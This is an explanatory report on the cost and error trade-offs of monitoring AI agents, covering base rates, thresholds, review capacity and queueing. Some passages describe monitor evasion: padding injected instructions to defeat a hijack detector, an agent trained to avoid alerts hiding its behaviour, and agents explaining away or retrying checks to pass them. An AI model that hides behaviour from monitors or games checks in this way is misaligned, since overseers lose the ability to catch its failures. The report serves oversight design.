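# The cost of monitoring AI agents, and the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures

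## What monitoring an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with a payment tool can send money itself. Organisations that run agents therefore use monitors, which are automated checks that examine an agent's behaviour and can raise an alert or block an action. A monitor can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or another language model. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (Partnership on AI, September 2025) uses the term "real-time failure detection" for monitors that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or call in a person. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society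 groups, and people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Stanford helped write the report.

Running a monitor takes money and time. Monitors also make mistakes, either by stopping harmless work or by letting a harmful action through. An operator (the person or team responsible for the agent) who reduces one kind of mistake will usually increase the other.

Firms have begun to try using agents to onboard new bank customers. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC* describes a trial at Incore Bank in Switzerland in which several agents extracted customer data from documents, checked it, gathered evidence, scored the risk and wrote a decision record for compliance staff. By the companies' own figures, the data extraction was up to 99% accurate, which still leaves errors to catch. Goldman Sachs plans to use Anthropic's Claude model for client onboarding, according to American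 Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*.

Suppose such an agent has finished its checks on a small import company and is about to call the tool that opens the account. The spelling of the director's name differs between the company register and the scanned passport.

### One action, from log to outcome

The software around the agent logs each tool call, along with its arguments, the reasoning that led to it and its result. The full record of one run is called its trajectory. More detailed logs cost more to store. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that if a bank keeps every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, the cost of storing and processing the data becomes impractical. They add that the data is held by several companies that do not share it. A less detailed log costs less,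 but a monitor cannot check what the log omits. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks do not produce these records consistently, so a bank cannot rely on its agent software to supply them.

The next step is the check, which a rule or a language model can do. A rule might compare the two spellings and stop on any mismatch. A language model reading the trajectory could catch something subtler, such as the agent noting the mismatch in its reasoning and explaining it away. The rule needs almost no computing power, but the language model has to process the whole trajectory, so the bank pays for a second model's work as well as the agent's. If the account cannot open until the check finishes, the applicant also waits. A two-stage monitor is meant to save on this by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only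 on what the first flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic screens model outputs this way.

Most monitors other than simple rules produce a score and alert when it reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. If the score is below the threshold, the agent's action, such as opening an account, goes ahead without review. Otherwise, the case goes to a reviewer, a person who examines alerts or approves actions and who may or may not be on the operator's team.

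Human review is hard to scale up. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the reviewer in an onboarding case has to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of the field as well as speed at clearing alerts. Many flags never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's own disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. After automated filtering and AI-written summaries, people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Whether that is too few depends on how good the filtering is.

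The reviewer then stops the action, allows it, or, if the account is already open, tries to reverse it. If the two spellings turn out to be ordinary transliterations of one name, stopping the action has delayed an honest customer and wasted the agent's work. The cost of wrongly blocking useful work is easy to leave out of the accounts because it comes as lost business rather than a bill.

Not every action can be reversed. The bank can close the account the next morning, but it may not get back a payment that left overnight. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how the operator could recover from them, and its default gate requires approval for the three classes where recovery is hardest to guarantee. It also warns that even if someone can compensate for an action later, the action may still do serious harm first. Software can make more actions reversible. *Parallax*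 (2026) proposes saving a snapshot of a file or database before the agent changes it, though the design cannot guarantee reversal once an action has effects outside the system.

### Before the action, during the run, afterwards

A check before the action holds the tool call until a monitor or a person clears it, so it can stop the account from being opened. Honest applicants have to wait too, so operators tend to keep such checks for the most important steps. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that approval still works.

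*ReplayRCA* (2026) turns this kind of check into a test. A language model supervises an agent in a simulated back office and decides before every irreversible action whether to intervene or let the agent proceed. It can intervene only once per run, by replacing the pending action with another. It is told that disrupting a run that would have succeeded counts against it, as does letting the agent make a mistake. Supervisors of real agents face the same two penalties, though usually less explicitly.

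Some failures are visible only across several calls. The onboarding agent might run the sanctions search with four different spellings until one comes back clean, and each search would look ordinary on its own. A monitor that follows the trajectory during the run can catch this and halt the agent before it opens the account, but it cannot take back anything the agent has already sent to an outside service.

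People could in principle monitor agents themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone should watch agents as they work, because reviewing finished outputs misses errors and no test before deployment can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. But the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. The study suggests the likely reason is that they gave their agents small, quick tasks. Many only checked the result. That may be sensible for a short piece of code that isn't yet in use, but it suits a bank less well, because an agent that opens accounts will already have opened one by the time there is a result to check.

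A check after the run can use the whole record, delays nobody, and can wait until computing time is cheap. It might find that six new accounts rest on the same forged utility bill. The bank can then freeze them and write a rule to block the next one. How much harm the check prevents depends on how quickly it flags the action, a person opens the flag, and the remedy follows that person's decision. When an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, two hours passed before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

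Partnership on AI recommends layering different kinds of checks, because each misses things that another can catch. It recommends heavier layering where an agent's actions are high-stakes or hard to undo, or where its tools leave it few limits on what it can do.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 applications that the onboarding agent is ready to approve. In 50 of them approval would be harmful, because the papers are forged or the customer is under sanctions. The monitor sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

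| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. In the table it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, a deliberately high figure that keeps the table readable. A miss is a harmful case that the monitor does not flag. The monitor misses 10 of the 50 harmful cases, so the miss rate is 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does flag, which is 40 in 50, or 80%.

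A false alarm is an alert or a block on harmless behaviour. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 38 in 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems, here 40 in 78, or 51%. Almost half of the alerts are false despite the 4% false-alarm rate, because that rate is a share of the 950 harmless cases rather than of the 78 alerts. People often confuse the two measures, and so may assume that a monitor with a 4% false-alarm rate is nearly always right when it alerts.

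If the operator now lowers the threshold, the monitor might catch 46 of the harmful cases instead of 40, but flag 133 harmless ones instead of 38. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers have about 17 more hours of work for six more catches, and precision falls to 26%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much one bad account costs the bank and on whether the reviewers stay attentive. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts or approval requests, most of them needless. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) cautions that reviews can get worse when requests come too often or leave too little time. In that case, the lower threshold may lead to fewer than six extra catches.

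An operator of a live agent sees only part of this table. Reviewing the 78 alerts shows which were real, but the ten missed failures are among the 922 cases that nobody opened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests testing human reviewers by slipping known-bad cases into the stream of approvals and counting how many they catch. The same method works on an automated monitor, provided that the planted cases resemble real failures.

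### Two meanings of "calibration"

In statistics, calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), it means that among all cases that receive the same estimate, the estimate should on average equal the share that turn out positive. If the monitor gives 200 applications a 10% chance of fraud, about 20 of them should be fraudulent. People also use "well-calibrated" more loosely to describe a monitor with a sensible threshold, one that neither overwhelms reviewers with alerts nor misses the serious cases.

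A perfectly calibrated monitor can still alert at the wrong threshold. Suppose the bank has set it to alert at 50%, and a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a needless alert. If a needless alert costs 1 unit, passing a case with fraud probability *p* has an expected cost of 20 × *p*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/21, a little under 5%. The monitor therefore passes every application between about 5% and 50%, even though flagging them would have a lower expected cost. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses this kind of balance to show that accurate probabilities let the operator work out where to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs change.

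*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of AI alignment failures, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The detector ranked cases well, scoring a random bad case above a random good one about nine times in ten on the median benchmark. But with the threshold at 50%, it flagged too few cases. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised the median F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.706 to 0.822. Most of that gain came from four benchmarks with unvalidated, rule-based labels. On benchmarks labelled by a judge, the improvement was small and possibly zero.

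The probabilities looked accurate when pooled over all 31 benchmarks, but on 24 individual benchmarks they were further off than chance would explain. This was mainly because bad cases in those benchmarks were either more common or rarer than the scores implied. A bank that buys a monitor with a good average record could have the same problem with its own customers.

Medical screening routinely separates ranking cases from estimating their risk. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) sets its threshold mainly from the order of the scores and corrects the probabilities separately, so that a rule such as "refer anyone above a given risk" keeps its meaning.

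### The claim about cost and calibration

Partnership on AI said in a September 2025 report that agents already take a lot of resources to run and that monitoring "can add comparable costs". It also said that "poorly calibrated" monitoring may overwhelm users and operators or miss critical failures. "Calibrated" seems to be used loosely here to mean that the alert threshold is well set, since a threshold set too low produces too many alerts and one set too high misses failures. However, a monitor that ranks cases badly will produce both errors at once, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

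*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, also argues that oversight can cost deployers a great deal and undermine the autonomy for which they wanted an agent. In July 2026, Srikumar, the lead author of the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen went further, arguing that no mature infrastructure yet exists to monitor agents at the volume companies deploy them. They also address the objection that companies should confine agents with sandboxes and limits on their abilities instead of monitoring them. They reply that limits only help against failures someone has foreseen. That seems right, but limits also reduce the amount of monitoring needed. For example, an onboarding agent with no tool for moving money needs no monitor on transfers.

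These arguments need testing. "Comparable" could mean one-tenth or twice the agent's cost, and the claim could be true for only some deployments. NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, still lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks among its open questions.

Arithmetic gives part of the answer, namely how many alerts a given monitor must produce and how many a team can clear. The rest has to come from evidence. Some of it comes from tests that plant harmful actions in agent runs and count how many the monitors catch. Other sources are measurements of computing, delay and money, experiments on people who answer alerts, records from deployed agents, incident reports, surveys of operators, and the long experience of hospitals, security teams and control rooms with alarms. Only the cost measurements bear directly on the word "comparable". Evidence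 on overwhelmed reviewers is older and more plentiful, but much of it comes from settings without AI agents.

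## Theory: why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

In the bank's table, 5% of applications were harmful and about half of the monitor's alerts were real. Most operators would expect their agents to do harm much less often. If harm were that rare, nearly all of the same monitor's alerts would be false, even though it would be no worse at telling good applications from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, explains why and gives a rule for choosing the threshold.

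### Overlapping scores

*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with a simplified test for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors measure the pressure in the eye. Suppose a reading below 10 always means a healthy eye, a reading above 40 always means disease, and readings in between occur in both groups. A clinic that diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or above finds 90% of the cases but also wrongly diagnoses half of the healthy patients. If it raises the threshold to 35, it wrongly diagnoses very few healthy patients, but more than half of the people with glaucoma go untreated.

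A monitor's scores for harmful and harmless actions overlap in the same way. An agent that deletes a folder may be clearing up its own temporary files or destroying a customer's records, and the tool call can look much the same. Harmful actions tend to score higher, but some harmless ones also score high, such as a large refund that the customer was owed. The same kind of overlap is why lowering the bank's threshold caught more harmful applications but also flagged more harmless ones. In a longer paper of the same year, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets and colleagues call this trade-off inevitable as long as the test's accuracy stays the same. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the operator needs a monitor whose scores overlap less, which usually means giving it better evidence or a better way of weighing it.

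The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where the monitor flags everything. A monitor that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal between these corners, and a good one produces a curve that bends towards the top left, where recall is high and the false-alarm rate is low. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), wartime analysts plotted each rate against the threshold, and the two rates were first plotted against each other in post-war radar work. Psychologists then adopted the graph.

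People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The area is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. In the glaucoma example it is 0.85. Neither the curve nor the area depends on how common harm is, so both are poor guides to how often an alert will turn out to be real harm.

### From error rates to precision

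Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a cause to the probability of its signs, supplies the missing step. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Out of all actions, a share *b* × *r* is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

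Take an operator whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The operator has to choose between two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real alerts a day | 9 | 7 |
| Missed harmful actions a day | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms a day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 6.5% |

Under setting A, a reviewer opens about 110 false alarms for every real failure. Perfect recall would barely help, because only ten of the 1,010 alerts, about 1%, would be real. At 70% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.007%, or about seven false alarms a day, for half of the alerts to be real.

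The formula is easier to reason about in odds. Dividing the harmful share by the harmless one gives

odds that an alert is real = (odds of harm before the alert) × (*r* / *f*)

Before any alert, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert under setting A multiplies those odds by 90, and one under setting B multiplies them by 700. Either alert is strong evidence of harm, but harm was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely afterwards.

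Even a good monitor can produce these figures. If the scores of harmful and harmless actions each follow a bell curve of the same width, A and B are two thresholds on a single monitor whose average scores for the two groups are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The area under its ROC curve would be about 0.995, meaning that a random harmful action would score higher than a random harmless one about 199 times in 200. A better monitor, with the averages 4.6 standard deviations apart, could keep recall at 90% with about 45 false alarms a day. It would raise fewer false alarms than either setting and miss fewer failures than B, and its precision would rise to about 17%.

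Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. A monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of these actions correctly, compared with 99.0% for setting A.

Tests of monitors tend to hide the problem because they use a far higher share of harmful cases than an operator would meet. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a failure detector on a set of runs in which 87% were failures, so precision was at least 97%. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, the detector caught 63% of the failures. The paper calculates that, at those two rates, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

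Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same habit in research on hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. They audited eleven evaluations. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. One of the detectors they built had an area under the curve of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

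### Axelsson's result

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, brought this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The paper begins with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Many people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

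He then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers wrote a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so harm is five times rarer than in the example above. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would be 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

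Axelsson proved that when intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. On his assumptions, that rate has to fall to around one in 100,000 before most alerts are real. The mathematics is sound, but the inputs were partly guesses. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he calls the underlying probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. He also believed that a security officer would stop trusting a detector if half its alerts were false. Nobody had tested that in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who ran power stations, mills and ships.

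He compared the standard with published test results. Several systems, particularly those that flag anything unusual, had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He did not prove that detectors could never meet the standard, and some came close, including those that look for known signs of an attack. But he was unsure how far those good results would carry over to real networks, because the tests had used simulated traffic or a single way of choosing the data.

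A security team that knows most alerts are false must still decide how to respond to them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is expensive and that ignoring them all makes the detector useless. To choose a policy between these extremes, the team has to estimate how much a false alarm and a missed intrusion each cost.

### The cheapest threshold

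The bank's threshold of one in 21 came from weighing the expected cost of a miss against that of a needless alert, and the same comparison works for any prices. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, given its score, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, flagging is cheaper when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The monitor should alert when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. This rule assumes that *p* is calibrated in the strict sense and that an alert on a harmful action prevents the harm.

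Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time. The table gives the expected daily cost of errors for two prices of a miss, leaving out the cost of running the monitor:

| | Setting A | Setting B | No monitoring | People review every action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A miss costs $50,000 | $55,000 | $150,500 | $500,000 | about $500,000 |
| A miss costs $500 | $5,500 | $2,000 | $5,000 | about $500,000 |

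When a miss costs $50,000, setting A is much cheaper than setting B, even though 99% of its alerts are false. It costs $4,500 more in reviewers' time but saves $100,000 by catching two more harmful actions. An even lower threshold would reduce the total cost further. On the bell-curve assumption, the cheapest threshold would catch 96% of the harmful actions and raise about 3,600 false alarms a day, for a total cost of about $36,000 and a precision of about 0.3%. An operator who judged the monitor by precision alone would raise the threshold instead, which would increase the total cost.

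When a miss costs $500, setting B has the lowest total cost, and setting A costs slightly more than having no monitor. The two settings cost the same when a miss costs about $2,250, because setting A catches two more harmful actions but raises 900 more false alarms at $5 each.

Swets and colleagues give a similar comparison for breast cancer screening, with illustrative numbers. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is at least 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 and falsely alarm 50. The better threshold depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does compared with a needless biopsy.

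A setting that produces many false alarms can be the right choice, but only if reviewers recognise the real alerts when they open them. Suppose reviewers spot every real alert among setting B's 107 a day, but those reviewing setting A's 1,009 get tired and dismiss some real ones. At $50,000 per miss, setting A loses its advantage once its reviewers recognise fewer than about 79% of the real alerts. In that case, the additional alerts have cost money and made the operator less safe.

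The rule also leaves out the limit on how many alerts a team has time to open. Swets and colleagues describe this problem in the inspection of aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that a very low threshold would produce an unworkable number of false positives, even though a missed crack could bring down an aeroplane. *F* stays fixed at $5 only while reviewers are free to open the alerts.

### Long runs

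An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, and the monitor can raise a false alarm on any of them. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action and errors are independent, the chance that a run of 200 harmless actions produces no false alarms is 0.996^200, or about 45%. The other 55% of such runs have at least one false alarm, and will be stopped unnecessarily if every alert stops the agent.

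At setting A's false alarm rate of 1% per action, 87% of harmless 200-action runs would have at least one false alarm, and at setting B's 0.1%, 18% would. To keep that share at 5%, the operator would need a rate of about one false alarm in 3,900 actions. A 1% rate per action is therefore quite different from a 1% rate per run. Axelsson faced the same difficulty when deciding how many log records should count as one event.

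The base-rate problem also remains when the operator counts runs instead of actions. The operator's 100,000 actions might make up 500 runs of 200 actions. If each of the ten harmful actions falls in a different run, 2% of runs are harmful, compared with 0.01% of actions. But setting B flags about 89 harmless runs, so precision rises only from 6.5% to about 8%.

The figure of 55% is probably too high for many real agents, because errors tend to cluster. A run usually involves one task and a few tools, so whatever causes one false alarm is likely to cause more in the same run. For example, suppose 2% of runs reset passwords, and the monitor wrongly flags one in five actions in those runs and none elsewhere. The average rate is still 0.4% per action, but only 2% of runs have false alarms, with about 40 in each. That is annoying for whoever runs those tasks, but a reviewer can perhaps settle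 all 40 with one decision. However the errors are distributed, the share of runs with a false alarm can't exceed 80%, which is 200 actions per run times 0.4%.

When a monitor's errors cluster, it is more likely to miss a harmful plan entirely. Suppose a plan takes three visible steps and the monitor catches each with 70% probability. If its errors were independent, it would catch at least one step 97% of the time. If an agent's explanation that fools the monitor at one step also fools it at the other two, the figure stays at 70%.

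The same caution applies to combining monitors. Suppose two monitors each have setting A's error rates, and the operator is alerted only when both flag an action. If their errors were independent, the operator would get about eight real alerts and ten false ones a day, which is a precision of 45%, compared with 0.9% for either monitor alone. The second monitor would add nothing except its running cost if it made exactly the same errors as the first.

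Language models do share errors. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models from three companies whether applying a given rule took judgement or only a fixed check. On text from financial and AI regulation, the models had different biases, and when all four agreed that a fixed check would do, they were right 97% of the time. On an agent's own operating rules, they tended to make the same mistake, and their unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time. Sorting rules is a different task from spotting harm, and Rhodes scored both sets against labels assigned by a language model. Still, an operator using two monitors should measure how often both fail on the same cases rather than assume that models from different companies fail independently.

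### Where the assumptions break down

Operators rarely know the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an unethical action from the steps that lead up to it, uses a base rate of 8%. At that rate, 44% of the flags from a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct. But the 8% is the share of chatbot queries that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* describes it as only the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.09% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

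Sampling gives a better estimate, but slowly. An operator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no harm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are harmful. That is ten times the rate in the worked example. The effect on the choice between settings A and B is large:

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Precision, setting A | Precision, setting B | Setting A is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
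|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.7% | $22,500 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 6.5% | $2,250 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 41% | $225 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 88% | $22 |

An operator who is sure that a miss costs at least $50,000 should choose setting A in every row, so the uncertainty doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal if a miss costs $2,000. *A Consequentialist Critique* argues for evaluating classifiers over a range of thresholds and base rates when people are unsure of them, and a table like this is a simple way to do it.

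Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built flagged none of the 825 harmless runs in their test, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of anything up to about 0.4%. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, the detector's precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

The harm from each kind of error is also uncertain, and it depends on what the test is used for. Swets and colleagues criticise how laboratories set thresholds for early HIV tests. The laboratories chose thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint, and then kept them for diagnosing people, where a false positive frightens a patient and leads to further tests. They also used the same thresholds for low-risk donors and visitors to methadone clinics, although infection rates differed greatly between these groups.

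An operator who gives every agent the same threshold makes both mistakes. The rule applies to each case separately, so a $50,000 transfer should trigger an alert on much weaker evidence than a $500 transfer. When no one can put a price on a miss, such as a leak of medical records, the operator still sets one implicitly by choosing a threshold. Choosing setting B over setting A, for example, implies that a miss costs less than $2,250. It is often easier to work out that figure and ask whether anyone would defend it than to estimate the cost directly.

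Even when the base rate and costs are fixed, precision can change with the mix of harmless runs. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of the detector described earlier for different mixes, at a 2% attack rate. It was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A company that moves its agents from routine bookings to server maintenance could see a similar drop even if the attack rate stayed the same.

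New tools raise the false-alarm rate more. When the researchers hid the tool names so that the detector recognised none of them, the rate rose from 19% to 66% at an unchanged threshold. For agents from a field of work that the detector had not seen in training, the rate was between 50% and 72%. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs from the new field lowered the rate to between 22% and 31%. An operator who adds tools every month would need to check the threshold about as often.

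The most serious difficulty is that attackers can adapt to the monitor. Signal detection theory treats the scores of harmful cases as given, like eye pressure in a medical test. But an attacker who knows roughly what the monitor looks for can lower those scores until they overlap with the harmless ones. The ROC curve then moves towards the diagonal, and no choice of threshold restores it. The same could happen without an attacker if, for example, a developer trained an agent to avoid alerts and it learned to hide the behaviour that caused them. Axelsson expected something similar from intruders, because a company that sells a detector cannot keep its attack signatures secret. In the largest tests he reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems.

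Abbasi and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not adapt, but they also tested one simple way to evade their detector. The detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, and an attacker writes part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions cut recall from 77% to 3%, while the false-alarm rate on harmless runs stayed at 19%. Because the detector then flagged a larger share of harmless runs than of attacks, an alert would be evidence that a run was harmless. They did not check whether padded instructions would still hijack an agent, so padding might make the attack less effective. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited had tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

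## Theory: how much review a team can do, and where to spend it

The comparison of settings A and B assumed that a false alarm costs $5 and that someone is always free to open it. At five minutes an alert, setting A's 1,009 alerts a day take about 84 reviewer-hours and setting B's 107 take about 9. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on alerts, setting A needs twelve reviewers and setting B needs one with a little help. An operator with two reviewers can't realistically choose setting A, however much a miss costs.

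The review load can also outgrow a team that keeps up today. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load as the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the reviewer's time on each, and both can rise at the same time. Suppose a company's alerts grow by 50% a year because it runs more agents, and the time per alert grows by 10% a year because the runs get longer. The load then grows by 65% a year, and a team with twice the hours it needs will have no spare hours left after about 17 months.

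### Queues near full load

Delays become serious well before the hours run out, because alerts arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, has one reviewer and an unlimited queue. Alerts arrive at random at a constant average rate, and review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. If λ alerts arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear μ per hour, the mean time from alert to resolution is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who clears 12 alerts an hour on average:

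| Alerts per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Mean time to resolution | Steps an agent takes meanwhile |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 20 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 100 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 200 |

Going from 10.8 to 11.4 alerts an hour adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the delay. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 alerts an hour, and a dozen extra arrive at once. If alerts normally arrive at six an hour, the reviewer has room for six more and clears the backlog in about two hours. At 10.8 an hour, clearing it takes ten hours, and at 11.4 it takes twenty. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because nobody can review alerts before they arrive.

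The last column assumes 30 seconds per step. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents as they run, gives tens of seconds for a typical model call and a few seconds or less for a tool call. An agent that keeps working while an alert waits for review could finish a 200-step run before anyone reviews it. If the agent stops for each alert instead, a task with several alerts could take most of a day.

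Besanson uses the model's multi-reviewer version to test whether human approval can work. For it to work, the expected wait for a reviewer must be shorter than the action's "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo the action without the cost mounting. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's approval, and the software refuses it if nobody answers.

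Even when the average wait fits the window, many alerts take longer. In the one-reviewer model, resolution takes 600 seconds on average at six alerts an hour, but 37% of alerts take longer than that. At 10.8 alerts an hour, 82% take longer than 600 seconds. The model leaves out that refused orders would leave the queue and shorten it somewhat. Refusing by default stops bad orders, but it also causes supply shortages when there are too few reviewers.

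Reviewers resolve alerts faster when they share a queue. If setting A's alerts arrived evenly around the clock, at 42 an hour, four reviewers always on duty would be busy 88% of the time and would resolve an alert in about 12 minutes on average. One reviewer working alone and equally busy would take about 40 minutes. Real delays are probably longer than either figure, because false alarms cluster and a single faulty tool can set off dozens in a few minutes.

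Because of congestion, $5 also understates the cost of a false alarm. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns two costs to each task sent to a person, a fixed cost for the reviewer's work and a delay cost that rises at least in proportion to the length of the queue. In the one-reviewer model, when six alerts arrive an hour, an extra alert adds about 20 minutes of total delay, including its own time and the time it adds for others. At 10.8 alerts an hour, it adds more than eight hours, mostly to other alerts, some of which may be real.

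### Recall times catch rate

An alert prevents no harm if a reviewer dismisses it. The share of harm caught is therefore the monitor's recall multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, meaning the share of real alerts they recognise and act on. A queue can lower the catch rate even when reviewers aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people reviewing AI output, finds that when attention is scarce it can be rational to check each item less carefully, because every extra minute spent on one item delays the items behind it. Missed errors may then come back as rework and lengthen the queue further.

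The catch rates in this table are invented (experiments on reviewers give measured ones):

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 70% |
| Harm caught if reviewers recognise 90% of real alerts | 81% | 63% |
| Catch rate under each setting's own workload | 30% | 90% |
| Harm caught under that workload | 27% | 63% |
| Daily cost of errors under that workload, at $50,000 a miss | $370,000 | $185,500 |

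Setting A catches more harm than setting B if reviewers do equally well under both. But if setting A's workload overwhelms reviewers, it catches less than half as much harm as setting B and costs twice as much.

Lowering the threshold might reduce the catch rate even if reviewers aren't overloaded. It sends them harmful actions with lower scores, and whatever lowered those scores may also make the actions look innocent to a person. An operator therefore can't assume that a catch rate measured at one threshold will hold at another.

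The order reviewers open alerts in also matters. Suppose a team under setting A has time for only 107 of its 1,009 daily alerts. If it opens them as they arrive, it will see about one real alert a day. If A and B are two thresholds on the same monitor, the 107 highest-scoring alerts are the ones setting B would have raised, and about seven of them are real. By opening the highest-scoring alerts first, the team therefore gets setting B's results without changing the threshold, provided the remaining 900 alerts don't distract it.

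### Sampling what nobody flagged

To find the failures that the monitor missed, someone has to read randomly chosen cases that raised no alert. When failures are common, a small sample is likely to include one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well people understand research done by AI. It calculates that if a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

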